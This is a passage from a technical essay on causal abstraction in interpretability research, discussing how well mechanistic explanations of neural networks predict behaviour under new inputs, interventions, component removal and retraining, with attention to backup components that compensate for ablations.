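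*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence that knowledge of mechanisms helps here. The paper tests two methods for predicting whether a language model's answers will be correct, in tasks that include symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the network has realised the key causal variables on a given input. Value probing reads off the values of those variables and predicts from them. Both methods worked well on inputs like those used to develop them. On inputs of a different kind, they did better than methods based on internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

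This result supports predictions about whether an intact network will be right, but it doesn't test predictions about a network with a part missing. Even for an intact network, a method that checks only the primary, P, could make wrong predictions. On an input where P has the wrong sign and the backup, B, corrects it, the method would predict a mistake that the network doesn't make. A variable that merges P and B would give the right prediction. An enlarged model, with separate variables for P and B, would also show that the network was right by a margin of 0.4 instead of 1 (with g = 0.7) and that it might fail if anything else went wrong.

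In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) try to make the abstraction itself robust to new inputs. They aim for a middle ground between an exact transformation, which has to hold for one distribution of external conditions, and a uniform abstraction, which has to hold for all of them. They consider every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance ε of the one observed in the data, and look for the state map with the smallest worst-case error across them. Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so a larger ε protects against larger shifts.

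The method of Felekis and colleagues takes the worst case over external conditions but only an average over interventions. In a network whose compensation varies from sentence to sentence, it could guard against a shift towards sentences where the backup is strong, but not against a shift from swaps to removals. Felekis and colleagues report that their abstractions also perform better when the intervention map is partly wrong, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee anything about untested interventions. Their theory also assumes linear state maps and causal models with added random noise, so applying it to a language model would take further work, including choosing a distance between texts.

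### A wrong explanation that passes every test

A small example shows how much can depend on the range of inputs. A network has two inputs, X1 and X2, which are either both 0 or both 1. A hidden neuron copies X1 and the output copies the neuron, so X2 has no effect. The high-level model is a chain in which Y1 determines Y2 and Y2 determines Y3. We align Y1 with X2, Y2 with the neuron and Y3 with the output.

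This alignment is wrong because it treats X2 as the cause of the output. Yet it predicts the output correctly for both inputs and when an experimenter sets the neuron to 0 or 1. It first fails on the input (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the network returns 1.

For any network and any limited set of inputs, somebody can construct a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more. Every method therefore needs some assumption about how new inputs relate to old ones before it can make predictions about them, and causal abstraction is no worse than other methods in this respect. That answers the complaint about prediction, but the explanation also gives the wrong cause for the inputs on which it was tested. A researcher who wanted to know how the network works would already have been misled on (1, 1).

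Another reply is to attach the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation. Explanations that hold only for typical inputs can be useful, and if the condition is stated, people at least know not to apply this one to (1, 0). The condition makes all the remaining predictions correct without making X2 a cause of anything.

The tests in the puzzle intervene only on the neuron, so they never separate two variables that normally agree, and the wrong explanation passes. It fails if an experimenter takes X2 alone from the other input, changing (1, 1) to (1, 0), because the high-level model predicts a change in the output but the output stays the same. Compensation can go undetected in the same way, because B stays at 0 as long as P and s agree. Ignoring B does not harm predictions about new inputs if P and s agree on all of them, but it becomes a mistake when something makes P and s differ.

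### Predictions about a changed value

Interchange interventions directly test what happens when a variable takes a different value, so IIA best supports predictions of this kind. A merged variable supports predictions about changing P and B together. Predicting the effect of changing P alone requires the enlarged model, because the result depends on how strongly B responds.

How well an approximate abstraction predicts the effect of an intervention can depend on how many units the intervention changes. Asiaee pruned a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping the 256 hidden units, out of 512, whose activations varied most. The tests then swapped each of these units with probability p. The pruned network matched the original in 99.0% of tests when p was 0.1, but in only 68.9% when p was 0.5.

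The transfer bound could not have predicted this drop. A test that swaps all 256 units is 5²⁵⁶ times as likely with p = 0.5 as with p = 0.1, so k is about 10¹⁷⁹ and the bound is too large to be useful. The actual error rose by a factor of about 31. When an intervention involves many components, even moderate changes in how researchers choose it can make k enormous. Researchers are then better off running new tests at the intended strength, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

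In a network that compensates, a backup that preserves the answer when someone sets P to −s may fail under a stronger clamp. The dose law also becomes unreliable outside the range of doses that Ahmad and colleagues tested.

### Predictions about a missing component

Removals are the hardest case for a high-level model that researchers have tested only with swaps, and the IOI circuit shows how swap results can mislead. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts and restored the three name movers to their values from the original prompts. This recovered 96.4% of the original behaviour on average, and 110 tests were enough to certify a recovery of at least 90%. Restoring these heads is therefore enough to bring back the right name, but the network doesn't need them to produce it. Removing the same three heads lowers the margin only slightly, because other heads compensate.

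Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a general error in interpretability research. They argue that patching shows that a component is sufficient to change the output under the tested conditions, but not that it is necessary or the only one that could do so. They reason that other pathways may produce the same behaviour, citing both the IOI backups and the Hydra effect.

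A merged variable can support the prediction that the answer will survive the removal of one part, if other evidence shows that compensation is strong enough. It can't predict the size of the loss. The enlarged model can predict that size, but only if the researcher has measured how B responds to removals. In the invented network, a value of g estimated from swaps would also work, because B responds to swaps and removals in the same way. In a network with a gated backup, the estimate from swaps would be g = 0, and the enlarged model would be no better than aligning S with P alone.

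Tests that remove one component at a time provide little evidence about the effect of removing several together. Beckers and colleagues defend using arbitrary interventions, rather than intervening on one variable at a time, because variables sometimes act together and only a joint intervention can distinguish two models. This applies to a primary component and its backup. In the invented network with g = 0.7, the losses from removing P and B separately add up to 0.3, but removing both eliminates the full margin of 1.

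The proportional rule for the IOI backups describes only averages, so for a single sentence it is usually easier to remove the head and measure the effect.

### Predictions about changed weights

Some changes to the weights are equivalent to removals. Deleting the weights that carry P's output to the rest of the network has exactly the same effect as setting that output to 0, so the evidence about removals applies. The framework of Geiger and colleagues can also represent other edits, since it includes interventions that alter a mechanism instead of fixing a value. But an abstraction supports predictions about these edits only if the intervention map covers them and the tests include them, and tests based on swaps don't include them.

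Further training is different because it can change every mechanism at once, including the backup. In the invented network the margin is

s(P + B) = sP + g(1 − sP)

so increasing g by a small amount raises the margin by 1 − sP times that amount. In the intact network P = s and this factor is 0, which means that training the network to increase its margin puts no pressure on g in either direction. After P has been removed the factor is 1, and the same training strengthens the backup. If g rises from 0.7 to 1, the enlarged model built before training predicts a margin of 0.7 for a network whose margin is now 1. Its equation for B had the right form, but the number in it is out of date.

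A researcher could use this calculation to guess which way g will move, but the guess would depend on both the enlarged model and a theory of training, which the abstraction doesn't contain. A merged variable has no g to predict. After further training, the safest course is to test the explanation again as if the network were new.

Model editing results also suggest caution. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits stopped working when the researchers rephrased the prompt, and in which several edits did not combine reliably. They attribute such failures to untested assumptions about transportability, or whether a causal effect measured under one set of conditions holds under another. The premise about k is a simple assumption of this kind, and it is false for a network whose mechanisms have changed, because error(i) is no longer the same.

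| Question | P and B merged | Separate variables for P and B |
|---|---|---|
| What will the network answer on a new input? | the answer, if the input resembles the tested ones | the answer, and whether B had to correct P |
| What if a variable had another value? | the result of changing P and B together | also the result of changing P alone |
| What if a component were missing? | at most that the answer survives | the average loss, if the tests included removals |
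| What if the weights changed? | nothing without new tests | the effect of edits that amount to a tested removal |

### Whether abstraction is enough

Geiger and colleagues are the most confident that causal abstraction faithfully describes a network's counterfactual behaviour. Their definition limits this claim to interventions that have a high-level counterpart. If the abstraction is exact, the claim is true by definition for swaps of this kind. Huang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that framework, go further and use internal mechanisms to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Their success is some evidence that the variables found by causal methods are useful beyond the original tests.

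Joshi and colleagues are much more doubtful. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish three levels of causal claim: association (what goes together), intervention (what a change does on average), and counterfactual (what would have happened in one particular case). They argue that ablations and patching support only claims about average effects on the tested prompts, while researchers often describe the results in stronger terms. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They mapped verbs such as "encodes" to levels of claim, and acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field.

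The distinction Joshi and colleagues draw between interventions and counterfactuals matters less for neural networks than for medicine. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once, but an experimenter can run a network on the same prompt with and without an attention head and observe both outcomes. Joshi and colleagues are right, though, that someone has to do the second run. A high-level model is useful for prediction when it lets us skip that run, and compensation between components is a reason to doubt its predictions about kinds of intervention that nobody has tried.

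Joshi and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, without asking whether the methods have found the true mechanism. They reply that success on a practice task is informative about another task only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. Compensation supports their reply. An explanation that leaves out a gated backup does as well on every swap as one that includes it, so a practice task made up of swaps can't show which to trust when a component fails. A pragmatist can accept this and add removals to the practice task, as would someone who wanted to find the true mechanism.
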